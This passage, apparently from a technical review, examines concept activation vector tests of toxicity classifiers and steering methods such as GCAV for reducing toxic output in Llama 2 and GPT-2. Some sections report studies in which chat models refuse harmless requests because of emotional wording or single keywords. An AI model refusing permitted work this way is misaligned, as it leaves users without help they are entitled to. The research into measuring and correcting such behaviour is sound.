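Most fairness tests measure outcome fairness by comparing a classifier's results across groups, for example by checking whether it wrongly flags the same share of harmless comments about each group. Procedural fairness concerns how the classifier reaches its results. Nejadgholi and colleagues call a classifier procedurally unfair if it ignores a feature for some groups or relies on it too much. They cite a survey about predicting whether offenders will reoffend, in which people generally thought it fair to use a person's criminal history but unfair to use their family's.

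A classifier can have the same error rate for two groups but make its errors for different reasons. Suppose it wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 harmless comments about each group, an error rate of 5%. All 50 flagged comments about the first group contain profanity, but only 30 of those about the second group do. The other 20 are compliments, which the classifier flags because they name the group. If compliments later make up 300 of the 1,000 comments about the second group, and the classifier still flags them all, that group's error rate rises above 30%.

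An outcome test would reveal the problem only if its data contained enough compliments. Concept sentences are easier to produce, because an analyst can generate them from a word list and doesn't have to label them as toxic or harmless. But the method requires access to the classifier's activations, and this study covered only one sentence pattern. It also examined comments about the groups, so it can't show how the classifier treats comments by their members.

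This may not be a test of procedure, though. The vectors are plain averages, so the TCAV scores may mostly reflect how toxic the classifier already rates the example sentences, as in the pandemic study. Either way, a model that gives "Black people are wonderful" a high toxicity score has a fault. Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest correcting it by adding positive comments about gay people, Black people and Muslims to the training data, along with very negative comments about disabled people.

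### False global sufficiency

Nejadgholi and colleagues (2023) asked to what extent a single concept determines a classifier's label. A concept is globally sufficient for a label if the label applies whenever the concept is present. Negative emotion is not sufficient for abuse, since "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed" expresses it without being abusive. It isn't necessary either, since an offensive joke may contain no negative words. A classifier has learned a false global sufficiency if it labels text as abusive whenever such a concept appears, regardless of context.

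They compared three RoBERTa classifiers, which they named after their training data. Civil is the model from the 2022 study. Jigsaw's developers trained it on Wikipedia comments as well as the Civil Comments data. TweetEval's developers fine-tuned it on only about 12,000 labeled tweets.

The first measure needs a challenge set, a collection of test sentences in which the concept is always present but only half the sentences are abusive. Nejadgholi and colleagues took 140 hateful sentences, such as "[group] are disgusting", and 140 harmless ones, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting", from an existing test suite called HateCheck. They computed each classifier's accuracy A(t) at every cut-off t between 0 and 1, then subtracted the area under that curve from 1:

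False sufficiency = 1 − ∫₀¹ A(t) dt

Because the two halves of the set are equal in size, the formula simplifies. The area under a curve showing the share of scores above each cut-off is the average score. If p̄₁ is the average predicted probability of abuse for the hateful sentences and p̄₀ is the average for the harmless ones, then

False sufficiency = ½[1 − (p̄₁ − p̄₀)]

False sufficiency depends only on the gap between the two averages. It is 0.50 when they are equal and 0.40 when they differ by 0.20. A classifier that gave every hateful sentence 0.6 and every harmless one 0.4 would separate them perfectly at a cut-off of 0.5, but its false sufficiency would be 0.40. A classifier that rated everything harmless would get 0.50, even though it never reacted to the concept. But each of the three classifiers labeled most of the sentences in both halves as abusive over a wide range of cut-offs.

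The other two measures use concept vectors and need no challenge set. The direction score is the ordinary TCAV score, the share of inputs with a positive sensitivity. The magnitude score also reflects how large those sensitivities are. With S(x) as the sensitivity of input x and X as the set of inputs,

Magnitude = (sum of S(x) over inputs with S(x) > 0) / |X|

For the five zebra photographs in the earlier example, the magnitude score is (3.0 + 2.2 + 1.4 + 0.6)/5 = 1.44. Kim and colleagues had already noted that a test could use the size of the sensitivities. Nejadgholi and colleagues expected a high magnitude to mean that a concept might override its context.

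They built the concept from sentences that describe the same seven groups with words for disgust or anger. This time they trained linear classifiers to separate the sentences from random tweets, and they tested the vectors on 2,000 tweets. The numbers in brackets are the scores for random concepts:

| Classifier | False sufficiency | Direction | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
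| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

TweetEval did worst on the challenge set. On average, it rated sentences like "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" just as abusive as the insults. It also had by far the highest magnitude score. Jigsaw's magnitude was no higher than its random baseline. The baseline is above zero because the formula leaves out negative sensitivities, so even a direction with no average effect gets a positive score.

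The two studies' results for Civil conflict. In 2022, very negative adjectives scored 0.87 for Toxicity, which shows a clear sensitivity to sentiment. In 2023, the direction score for the same model was not significantly different from chance, although its magnitude was. Both the word lists and the method for constructing the vectors had changed, and neither study varied one while holding the other fixed, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Someone deciding whether to use this model could get opposite answers about its reliance on negative language, depending on which study they read.

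### Whether the measures agree

Nejadgholi and colleagues say that the concept scores lead to similar conclusions to the challenge set and are preferable because nobody has to write test sentences. Agreement on the order of three classifiers is weak evidence, because there are only six possible orders. Civil and Jigsaw are also nearly tied on both measures, so the main finding is that TweetEval ranks worst.

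A further experiment gives a better test. The researchers wrote new challenge sets for disgust, anger, sadness and fear, using groups such as doctors and football players, and built concepts from "They are [emotion word]". Each cell below gives false sufficiency first and magnitude second:

| Emotion | Civil | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.36 / 0.20 |
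| Anger | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.36 / 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.13 |

TweetEval again has the highest value on both measures for every emotion. For anger, though, Civil nearly matches TweetEval on the challenge set (0.35 against 0.36), while its magnitude score is much lower (0.02 against 0.17). Anyone who relied on the magnitude score would have chosen Civil and missed its over-reliance on anger.

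The two measures also rank Civil and Jigsaw in opposite orders, since Civil has higher false sufficiency but lower magnitude for all four emotions. They disagree within each classifier too, where disgust has the lowest false sufficiency of the four emotions but the highest magnitude.

Magnitude and sufficiency disagree partly because magnitude measures how strongly a classifier reacts to a concept in random tweets, while sufficiency depends on whether other words can cancel that reaction. Suppose "disgusting" adds 4 to one classifier's abuse score and "stop calling" subtracts 6. In another classifier, "disgusting" adds 2 and "stop calling" has no effect. The first classifier has the higher magnitude, even though the second is the one that ignores the context.

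The magnitude score also depends on the scale of the activations. If two classifiers always gave the same answers, but one had activations twice as long, its sensitivities along a unit vector would be half as large, which would halve its magnitude score and leave its direction score unchanged. This dependence on scale is a serious weakness in a measure meant for comparing classifiers. The random baselines help, and TweetEval's magnitude score is 15 times its baseline, which makes the finding about that classifier more convincing.

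The new challenge sets have weaknesses too. Each emotion has only five abusive and five harmless templates, which the researchers filled in with eight groups. In the published examples, the abusive and harmless sentences use different emotion words. For sadness, an abusive sentence calls a group "pathetic" and a harmless one describes a group as "crushed" by injustice. A classifier could tell these sentences apart by the emotion words alone, without using context. The HateCheck sentences are a fairer test, since "disgusting" and similar words appear in both abusive and harmless sentences.

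Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend using the concept scores only to compare classifiers, and only for concepts already known to matter for the label and likely to be over-represented in training data. They also warn that failing to find a false relationship doesn't mean a model is free of flaws. Given the results for anger, testing classifiers directly on sentences such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" seems safer wherever someone can write them. The concept scores may still help decide which sentences to write.

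### A substitute for the class score in generative models

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, applied a similar test to generative models, with the probability of a chosen reply in place of the class score. They studied models that take in both images and text, showed them photographs of skin lesions, and asked whether each lesion was benign or malignant. For a reply of L tokens, their score was

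s = (1/L) Σₜ log P(token t | image, prompt and earlier tokens)

Dividing by L keeps long replies from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. Janizek and colleagues averaged the sensitivities of this score over all images instead of counting their signs.

They also checked the results against real changes to the input. They trained OpenFlamingo-4B, an open-weight model, on artificial images in which features such as color and shape predicted the label to different degrees, then measured how much each feature affected the output. Across eight pairs of features, the correlation between sensitivity and measured effect was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six pairs, but the method failed for the two pairs that concerned an object's position.

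In a harder test with the six successful pairs, a feature that counted against the label in training appeared with the label in the test images. The concept test gave the correct sign for that feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations between images and outputs. This is good evidence that sensitivities can reflect what a generative model uses, although the concepts were simple visual ones, very different from harmfulness.

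Refusal has no single reply to measure, because a model can decline a request in many ways. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, compared two sets of possible first tokens, a set R typical of refusals and an equally large set C typical of compliance. If g_t is the model's score for token t, their refusal margin is

m = log Σ_{t in R} exp(g_t) − log Σ_{t in C} exp(g_t)

Differentiating m along a concept vector gives

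S_m = Σ_{t in R} q_t S_t − Σ_{t in C} q_t S_t

where S_t is the sensitivity of token t's score and q_t is the token's share of the probability within its own set. The sensitivity of refusal is therefore a weighted average for the refusal tokens minus a weighted average for the compliance tokens. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses a similar score for models that take images, but compares refusal tokens with every other token in the vocabulary. One of its example refusal tokens is "I", which can also begin a helpful answer.

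The margin and the refusal rate in complete replies don't always change in the same direction. When Miao and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along a random direction, the average margin rose by 0.30, but refusals of harmless requests fell from 17.2% to 15.6%. In Qwen3-8B, a push away from refusal lowered the margin by 0.39, but refusals rose from 6.3% to 8.3%. Part of the mismatch may arise because they changed one token's activation when measuring the margin but kept applying the change throughout the reply when counting refusals.

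### Estimating bias without a test set

*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced BiasLens, which doesn't require choosing an output because it compares concepts with one another inside the model. To look for gender bias about doctors, for example, it measures whether the model's representation of "doctor" is more similar to that of "male" or "female".

For each concept, GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences, and a linear classifier at every layer learns to separate them from 150 passages of random web text. BiasLens then runs a single prompt through the model and pushes the activation along the concept vector at each layer until that layer's classifier is 99.9% confident that the concept is present. It passes the final activations with and without the push through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of mostly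 zero numbers that are easier to interpret. The difference between the two lists, after normalization, is the concept's representation c. The bias score for a target concept and two reference concepts is

Bias = |cos(c_target, c₁) − cos(c_target, c₂)|

where the cosine is 1 for representations that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Gao and colleagues report that BiasLens agrees strongly with existing measures of bias, with rank correlations above 0.85, but only 4 of the 18 correlations in their main comparison are that high. Agreement was strongest with a measure of the gap in accuracy between reviews that mention a concept and reviews that don't, where the correlations were 0.94 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.94 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each correlation is based on only six concepts, such as food and service, so it has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.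 For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with a different fairness measure was −0.94, meaning that the concepts rated more biased by BiasLens tended to be rated less biased by that measure.

The score is also an absolute value. For Gemma 2 2B, comparing "male" and "female" gave 0.12 for the concept of pain, but this doesn't show which gender the model associates more closely with pain. The table of medical results has no baseline from unrelated concepts, so it is hard to judge whether 0.12 is large.

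Gao and colleagues take classifier accuracies above 99% as a sign that their concept vectors are meaningful. But the classifiers may partly have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style, because the contrasting text came from the web. Subtracting one cosine from the other should remove some of this shared style component. The prompts could matter too, since Gao and colleagues used different ones for different models and chose them partly for how well steering worked.

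BiasLens is quick and could suggest associations to investigate. But it measures only similarity between representations, so it doesn't show that a model would treat a patient differently.

### Concept tests of refusal

There seems to be no published TCAV test of refusal or harmfulness in a text-generating model. In the closest study, Miao and colleagues added a first-person statement of emotion to requests from safety test suites without changing the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.2% to 21.4%. In both models they tested, emotional wording moved the activations for harmless requests toward refusal and raised the refusal margin. Harmful requests showed no consistent shift. Emotional wording can therefore mislead chat models, much as negative emotion can mislead abuse classifiers.

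That experiment measures how far emotional wording moves an activation along a refusal vector. A TCAV test would instead move the activation along an emotion vector and measure the refusal margin. The matched requests provide this emotion vector, which is the difference in mean activation between their emotional and plain versions. The TCAV score would be the share of harmless requests for which S_m along that vector is positive, and the analyst would compare it with the scores of random vectors.

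Other researchers have studied false refusals by changing the prompts or the training data. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) traces some refusals of harmless requests in small open-weight models to a single word. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) finds that refusals by models given personas also depend on the task. Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, refused 74% of the time when asked to judge offensiveness with a prompt that did not require an answer. The wording of the prompt made little difference when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

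An experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) would be a good test case for TCAV on refusal, because the cause of the refusals is known. The researchers trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version, they added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 responses tied to one keyword. Each version then complied less often with harmless requests containing its own keyword, but about as often as before with those containing the other keywords. If TCAV works for refusal, the vector for each keyword should score highest in the version trained to refuse on that keyword.

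## Reducing toxic output in Llama 2 by subtracting a toxicity vector

The toxicity studies described so far measured how a classifier reacts to a concept, but a concept vector can also change what a generative model writes. In *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained toxicity vectors inside Llama 2, an open-weight model family that Meta released in 2023, and subtracted them while the model was writing. This method, called Generation with Concept Activation Vectors (GCAV), halved the chat version's average toxicity score on prompts likely to provoke abuse. It lowered the score of the base version, which has no chat or safety training, by at most 16%.

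### How GCAV learns and subtracts the vector

The training data is a small set of contrasting prompts, such as 100 pairs. For toxicity, one group of prompts has a prefix that asks for toxic text, and the other has a prefix that asks for non-toxic text. Zhang and colleagues run all the prompts through the model and record the activation e after each layer. At every layer, they then train a logistic classifier to tell the two groups apart:

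P(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·e + b)))

P(e) is the estimated probability that the activation belongs to the toxic group. The concept vector for that layer is v = w/‖w‖, as is usual for a linear classifier.

GCAV-Input labels each training activation by its prompt, so a prompt that asks for toxic text counts as a toxic example even if the chat model politely declines. A vector trained on many such refusals would partly represent that the model was asked for toxic text, rather than that it is about to write some. GCAV-Output removes these cases by keeping only the prompts whose replies match their labels.

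During generation, GCAV pushes the activations at selected layers away from toxicity, using a negative steering strength ε. It computes ε for each prompt from the classifier's probability of toxicity, and leaves the activations unchanged if that probability is already low enough. ActAdd, an earlier steering method (Turner et al., 2023), uses the same ε for every prompt.

### The test prompts and the other methods

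The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of sentence openings for testing whether a model continues them with toxic text. One test set had the 1,000 most toxic prompts, and the other had 1,000 chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues measured the average toxicity of the replies with Perspective API, a free Google service that rates text from 0 to 1.

The experiment compared GCAV with the unsteered model and three other methods. The first instructs the model to avoid toxic text. The second, ActAdd, takes a direction from the activations of paired prompts and adds it at a fixed strength. The third, Arithmetic, changes the next-token probabilities rather than the activations, using formulas that combine several probability distributions.

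Any method can lower toxicity by making the model write nonsense, so the study also reports perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log P(token t | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The scoring model here was the larger Llama-2-13b-chat. These are the results for the 1,000 most toxic prompts:

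| Method | Chat model: toxicity | Chat model: perplexity | Base model: toxicity | Base model: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.181 | 13.7 | 0.415 | 6.2 |
| Instruction | 0.191 | 60.0 | 0.445 | 4.3 |
| Arithmetic | 0.163 | 6.8 | 0.214 | 173.9 |
| ActAdd | 0.162 | 34.1 | 0.403 | 6.6 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 | 8.2 | 0.349 | 4.4 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.088 | 21.3 | 0.396 | 5.5 |

On the chat model, Llama-2-7b-chat, GCAV-Output cut the toxicity score by 51%, compared with 10% for ActAdd. On the base model, Llama-2-7b, GCAV-Input cut the score by 16%, GCAV-Output by 4% and ActAdd by 3%. Even with GCAV-Input, the base model's score was nearly twice that of the unsteered chat model, so Meta's own training reduced toxicity far more than subtracting a vector did.

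Filtering the training prompts by their replies improved results on the chat model but worsened them on the base model. Zhang and colleagues describe the base model as weak at following instructions, so it may often have failed to follow the prefixes, which would have left GCAV-Output with fewer or less typical examples. They don't test this explanation.

The instruction to avoid toxic text raised the toxicity score slightly on both models and both test sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that toxic words in the instruction may be responsible. GCAV outperformed this instruction, but that doesn't show it would outperform a well-written one.

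For random prompts, where there is less toxicity to remove, GCAV-Output lowered the chat model's toxicity score from 0.096 to 0.062 and the base model's from 0.112 to 0.100. The main comparison has no random-vector control, so it is unclear how much of the reduction is due to the toxicity vector in particular.

### Why the Arithmetic baseline scored well on the base model

Arithmetic had the lowest toxicity score on the base model, 0.214, but Zhang and colleagues excluded it from the comparison because of its high perplexity. Its replies were often short and unrelated to the prompt, such as "What?", "Why?" and "Me too". Such replies score well because they contain nothing toxic, but they are useless as continuations.

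They were right to exclude it, though the example replies are better evidence than the perplexity. Zhang and colleagues computed perplexity from the prompt and the reply together. If the prompt's tokens count toward the average, short replies almost always get a high perplexity. Suppose a 20-token prompt has a perplexity of 100 and the reply has a perplexity of 4. The combined perplexity is 5.5 if the reply has 180 tokens but 75 if it has two, even though both replies are equally predictable.

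The problem also seems limited to the base model. On the chat model, Arithmetic had the lowest perplexity of any method and about the same toxicity as ActAdd.

It is harder to tell from these numbers how much GCAV itself harms fluency. On the chat model, GCAV-Output raised the combined perplexity from 13.7 to 21.3, but the perplexity of the reply alone fell slightly, from 74.9 to 71.8. Lower perplexity also doesn't always mean better writing, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Some of the paper's examples of style and topic control show that steering can damage a reply without making it unreadable. When Zhang and colleagues steered the chat model toward formal language, it introduced itself with "Please, please, please, give me the honor to assist you". When they steered it toward film and asked about a building, it described film studios and repeated the word "film" in almost every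 phrase.

### Sentiment control and the claim of a consistent lead

Zhang and colleagues also used GCAV to change sentiment. They took 1,000 negative film reviews, cut each to its first 32 tokens, and had the model continue it in a positive tone. They then used a separate sentiment classifier to check whether the continuation was positive.

| Method | Chat model: success | Chat model: perplexity | Base model: success | Base model: perplexity |
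|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.528 | 2.7 | 0.478 | 3.7 |
| Arithmetic | 0.484 | 10.4 | 0.496 | 45.4 |
| ActAdd | 0.424 | 24.9 | 0.455 | 3.7 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.501 | 16.7 | 0.469 | 4.4 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.557 | 5.1 | 0.483 | 4.0 |

The paper's table contradicts its claim that GCAV consistently outperforms the other methods in control success. On the base model, Arithmetic succeeded more often than GCAV-Output (0.496 against 0.483), although with much higher perplexity. GCAV-Input did worse than a plain instruction on both models.

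Most of these differences are too small to support a ranking. With 1,000 reviews and a success rate near 0.5, the standard error is about 0.016 for each rate and about 0.022 for the difference between two independent rates. Arithmetic's lead of 0.013 on the base model could easily be chance. So could GCAV-Output's lead of 0.029 over the instruction on the chat model, although comparing the methods review by review might give a more precise answer. The table also omits the unsteered model, so it doesn't show how much any method improved the success rate.

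The toxicity result for the chat model is much stronger than the sentiment result. GCAV-Output's score was 0.074 below the next best method outside GCAV, and it had the lowest score on the random prompts. The abstract's claim of state-of-the-art performance fits this experiment better than it fits the paper as a whole.

### What the toxicity score measures

The published average toxicity score fell from 0.181 to 0.088, but this doesn't show whether Llama 2 gave fewer seriously abusive replies. If every toxic reply scores 0.90 and every harmless one scores 0.05, the number of toxic replies dropped from about 154 per 1,000 to about 45. The average would also halve if every reply became slightly less rude and none had been seriously abusive to begin with. No people rated the replies in the main experiments.

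Perspective API is also a flawed measure of toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. It explains that the scores do not correspond to how severe a text is or how many people would object to it. The service tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English and content about LGBTQIA+ people, and to miss hate speech that depends on background knowledge. A steering method could therefore lower the score by making a model avoid mentioning certain groups or using certain dialects, without reducing indirect abuse.

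Perspective's scores helped identify the toxic prompts when RealToxicityPrompts was built, and Perspective also scored the replies. Hartmann and colleagues warn that errors can go unnoticed when the same tool is used for both tasks.

Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which runs the service, has also retrained the underlying model without giving users version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Pozzobon and colleagues that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. Scores collected at about the same time in the same experiment may still be comparable, but comparing scores across papers is much riskier.

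According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped handling new requests for access after February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets for researchers to keep studying the tool. That archive can't score new text, so from 2027 nobody will be able to repeat the GCAV experiment with the original measure or use that measure to compare GCAV with a new method.

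The paper appeared in April 2025, but both models date from 2023 and have only 7 billion parameters. The experiment doesn't show how much subtracting a toxicity vector would help in a larger or more recent chat model, whose unsteered replies may already have lower toxicity scores.

### One toxicity vector against preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues had already tried subtracting a toxicity vector in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments, using last-layer activations averaged over all tokens. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then subtracted its vector from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

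They compared this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which retrains a model on pairs of texts so that the preferred text in each pair becomes more likely. Here, each pair had a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. Lee and colleagues set the steering strength to give a perplexity similar to the retrained model's, which makes the comparison fairer:

| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
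|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Probe vector subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Retrained with DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Subtracting one vector achieved about 85% of the reduction in toxicity that retraining did, with almost the same increase in perplexity. The GCAV study used perplexity to measure how natural the model's replies to toxic prompts were, whereas Lee and colleagues used it to measure how well the altered model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text. They also compared the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences with the real continuations, and the overlap stayed at 0.193.

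Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know what DPO changes inside the model. They used the probe vector to find weights that push the model toward toxic words. These weights were almost identical after retraining, but the retrained model activated them less often. When they made seven of them easier to activate, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level.

A later study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), started from the 256 internal vectors most similar to a toxicity probe in each of several models. It counted a neuron as toxic only if a toxic word was among the ten tokens closest to its vector, and fewer than 0.05% of the neurons qualified. Setting these neurons in the original model to their post-DPO activations reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Amplifying toxic components can therefore bring toxicity back,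 even though suppressing them explains only a small part of how DPO reduces it.

### A separate vector for each kind of toxicity

A single vector may also represent some kinds of toxicity better than others. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, pointed out that the training comments for toxicity probes are unbalanced. Their dataset had 8,449 obscene comments and 7,877 insults, but only 1,405 identity attacks and 478 threats. A probe trained on all of them might mostly learn obscenity and insults.

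They trained five vectors instead, one for each of these four categories and one for toxic comments that fit none of them. The vectors for insults and obscenity were still very similar, with a cosine of 0.76, so Cho and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|

The penalty, weighted by λ, pushes the vectors w for different categories apart. It reduced the average cosine between them from about 0.36 to 0.25, but the cosine between the insult and obscenity vectors fell only to 0.71.

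At each step of generation, the method compares the five vectors with the model's average activation over all tokens so far. It subtracts only the vector with the highest cosine similarity, or nothing if all five similarities are negative. The strength of the subtraction also varies from token to token.

Cho and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They sorted the 1,199 provocative prompts by the category in which Perspective scored each one highest, and compared one general vector with the five separate ones, using a fixed steering strength for the five:

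| Category of prompt | Unsteered | One vector | Five vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Identity attack | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

The single vector reduced toxicity by 48% for obscenity and 47% for insults, but by 41% for threats and only 32% for identity attacks. This supports the idea that one vector can be less effective for rarer categories. Cho and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the vector as failing in those categories, since it still reduced the toxicity score by about a third or more.

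Imbalance between categories can't fully explain the improvement. Insults were one of the two most common categories, yet the five vectors nearly halved the insult score compared with the single vector. The vectors for the four named categories alone gave an overall score of 0.274, worse than the single vector's 0.224. Adding the vector for uncategorized toxic comments lowered the score to 0.140. The advantage seems to come from covering more kinds of toxicity, including kinds that the labels don't describe, and not just from giving rare categories their own vector.

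The full method, with variable strength, lowered the overall score on GPT-2 Large from 0.415 to 0.089, a 79% reduction. The score for ActAdd was 0.332. On GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, the full method lowered the score from 0.483 to 0.103, while the single vector lowered it to 0.335.

On GPT-2 Large, the method barely changed perplexity on Wikipedia text (18.78, compared with 18.77 for the unsteered model), while the single vector raised it to 20.11. But this comparison favors a method that steers only when it detects toxicity, because Wikipedia articles contain little toxic text. The test shows that the method leaves harmless text alone, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the model still writes well when the method steers it.

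The human ratings are more informative on that point. Four language-processing experts compared pairs of continuations for 100 of the provocative prompts. They chose the method's text as less toxic more often than text from the unsteered model or any of the three competing methods, and rated it about as natural as the unsteered model's. This is a small study of an old model, but the GCAV paper's main experiments include no comparable human evaluation.

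### Directions from sparse autoencoders

GCAV and the probe studies need examples of toxic and non-toxic text to find their directions. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) instead took directions from sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained. As in BiasLens, the autoencoder converts an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Each feature has a direction d, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by its feature's value and adding the results.

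To find the toxic features, Goyal and colleagues fed profane and derogatory words through the model and recorded which features became active. They checked the candidates by hand, using published descriptions of each feature, and kept three to eight per layer. To steer, they subtracted a feature's direction from the activation:

e′ = e − α m d

Here α is the steering factor and m is either 0 or 1, set by one of three rules. Constant steering sets m to 1 for every token. Per-input steering sets it to 1 for the whole text if any token activates the toxic feature, and per-token steering sets it to 1 only for the tokens that do. Setting the toxic feature to zero instead had a moderate effect and did worse than DPO.

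They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, on the same 1,199 prompts that Lee and colleagues used. Perplexity can be high on such provocative prompts regardless of the method, so they also had GPT-4o-mini rate the fluency of 250 continuations from 0 to 2.

Results differed greatly between models. On GPT-2 Small, strong constant steering brought toxicity close to zero, but almost all the text was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, so the near-zero score has the same weakness as Arithmetic's low score on Llama 2. Steering only when a toxic feature was active preserved fluency much better but removed less toxicity. On Gemma-2-2B, constant steering lowered the score to 0.11 at the highest strength, with little change in fluency. The clearest exception was per-input steering at the highest strength in a later layer, which produced more incoherent text. Goyal and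 colleagues suggest that Gemma's larger size or its different type of autoencoder may explain the difference between the models, but they did not test the two separately.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the damage to GPT-2 Small. Even at the highest strength, the model's accuracy fell by at most about 6 percentage points on any of the seven benchmarks, most of which are multiple choice. A model can still rank the given answers correctly when it can no longer write a coherent sentence, so stable benchmark scores are poor evidence that steering has left its writing intact.

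Goyal and colleagues scored toxicity with Detoxify, an open-source classifier, so that others can repeat their measurements after Perspective closes. They found a correlation of 0.91 between the two tools' scores on one set of outputs. Detoxify's developers trained it on data released by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, so the scores may correlate partly because the tools share a definition of toxicity and some mistakes.

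The Gemma model's toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average with an autoencoder of about 65,000 features than with one of 16,000. The larger autoencoder had split toxicity into narrower features, so removing any one of them left more toxicity in place. When Goyal and colleagues subtracted the combined directions of all the toxic features they had found, the difference between the two autoencoders shrank to 0.01.

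## Choosing steering strength and layers from a concept classifier

Most steering methods add a vector at the same strength for every prompt. A strength that suits a very hostile prompt may be too much for a mildly rude one, and it needlessly changes the activations of polite prompts. GCAV instead computes a strength for each prompt, using the same toxicity classifier that supplies its vector. It halved the toxicity score of Llama 2's chat version.

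### The smallest shift that reaches a target

At a given layer, the classifier converts an activation e into the log-odds of toxicity, w·e + b, and then into a probability P(e). The function logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) converts a probability back into log-odds. Zhang and colleagues choose a target probability p₀ and look for the steering strength ε closest to zero that satisfies

P(e + εv) ≤ p₀

The vector v is w/‖w‖, so w·v = ‖w‖, and moving the activation by ε changes the log-odds by ε‖w‖:

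w·(e + εv) + b = w·e + b + ε‖w‖

Setting the right-hand side equal to logit(p₀) and solving for ε gives

ε = (logit(p₀) − b − w·e) / ‖w‖

GCAV uses this value only if P(e) is above p₀. Otherwise the activation already meets the target, and ε is 0. To add a concept, GCAV uses the same formula, but only if the probability is below the target.

Suppose that ‖w‖ = 2 and the target is 0.1, which corresponds to log-odds of −2.20. A hostile prompt with log-odds of 3 has a probability of 0.95, and its steering strength is (−2.20 − 3)/2 = −2.60. Milder prompts get a weaker push or none:

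| Prompt | Log-odds | Probability of toxicity | Steering strength ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 3 | 0.95 | −2.60 |
| Mildly rude | −1 | 0.27 | −0.60 |
| Polite | −3 | 0.05 | 0 |

Lower targets need stronger pushes. For the hostile prompt, a target of 0.01 gives ε = −3.80, and a target of 0.0001 gives −6.11.

Zhang and colleagues found that the computed strength correlated positively with the toxicity of the prompt. The formula always gives a higher strength for activations that the classifier rates as more toxic, so the correlation mainly confirms that the classifier's ratings rise with prompt toxicity. It doesn't show that the increases in strength were the right size.

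Shifting the activation along v reaches the target over the shortest distance. A shift of length t at an angle θ to v changes the log-odds by t‖w‖cos θ, which is largest when θ is zero. But the formula doesn't account for the effect on the text, which can be large even when the shift is short.

### How the classifier's training changes the strength

The formula depends on ‖w‖, and ‖w‖ depends on how the analyst trained the classifier. What follows is a derivation from the formula, not an experimental result. The signed distance from the activation to the classifier's boundary is D = (w·e + b)/‖w‖, which is positive on the toxic side. Substituting it into the rule gives

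ε = logit(p₀)/‖w‖ − D

The term −D moves the activation to the boundary, where the probability is 0.5. The term logit(p₀)/‖w‖ then moves it past the boundary to the target. The distance past the boundary depends on how steeply the probability changes there, which ‖w‖ measures.

The hostile prompt has D = 3/2 = 1.5. Now suppose another classifier has exactly the same boundary, and therefore the same v and the same D, but ‖w‖ = 20. The strength becomes −2.20/20 − 1.5 = −1.61. For the same prompt at the same distance, different values of ‖w‖ give:

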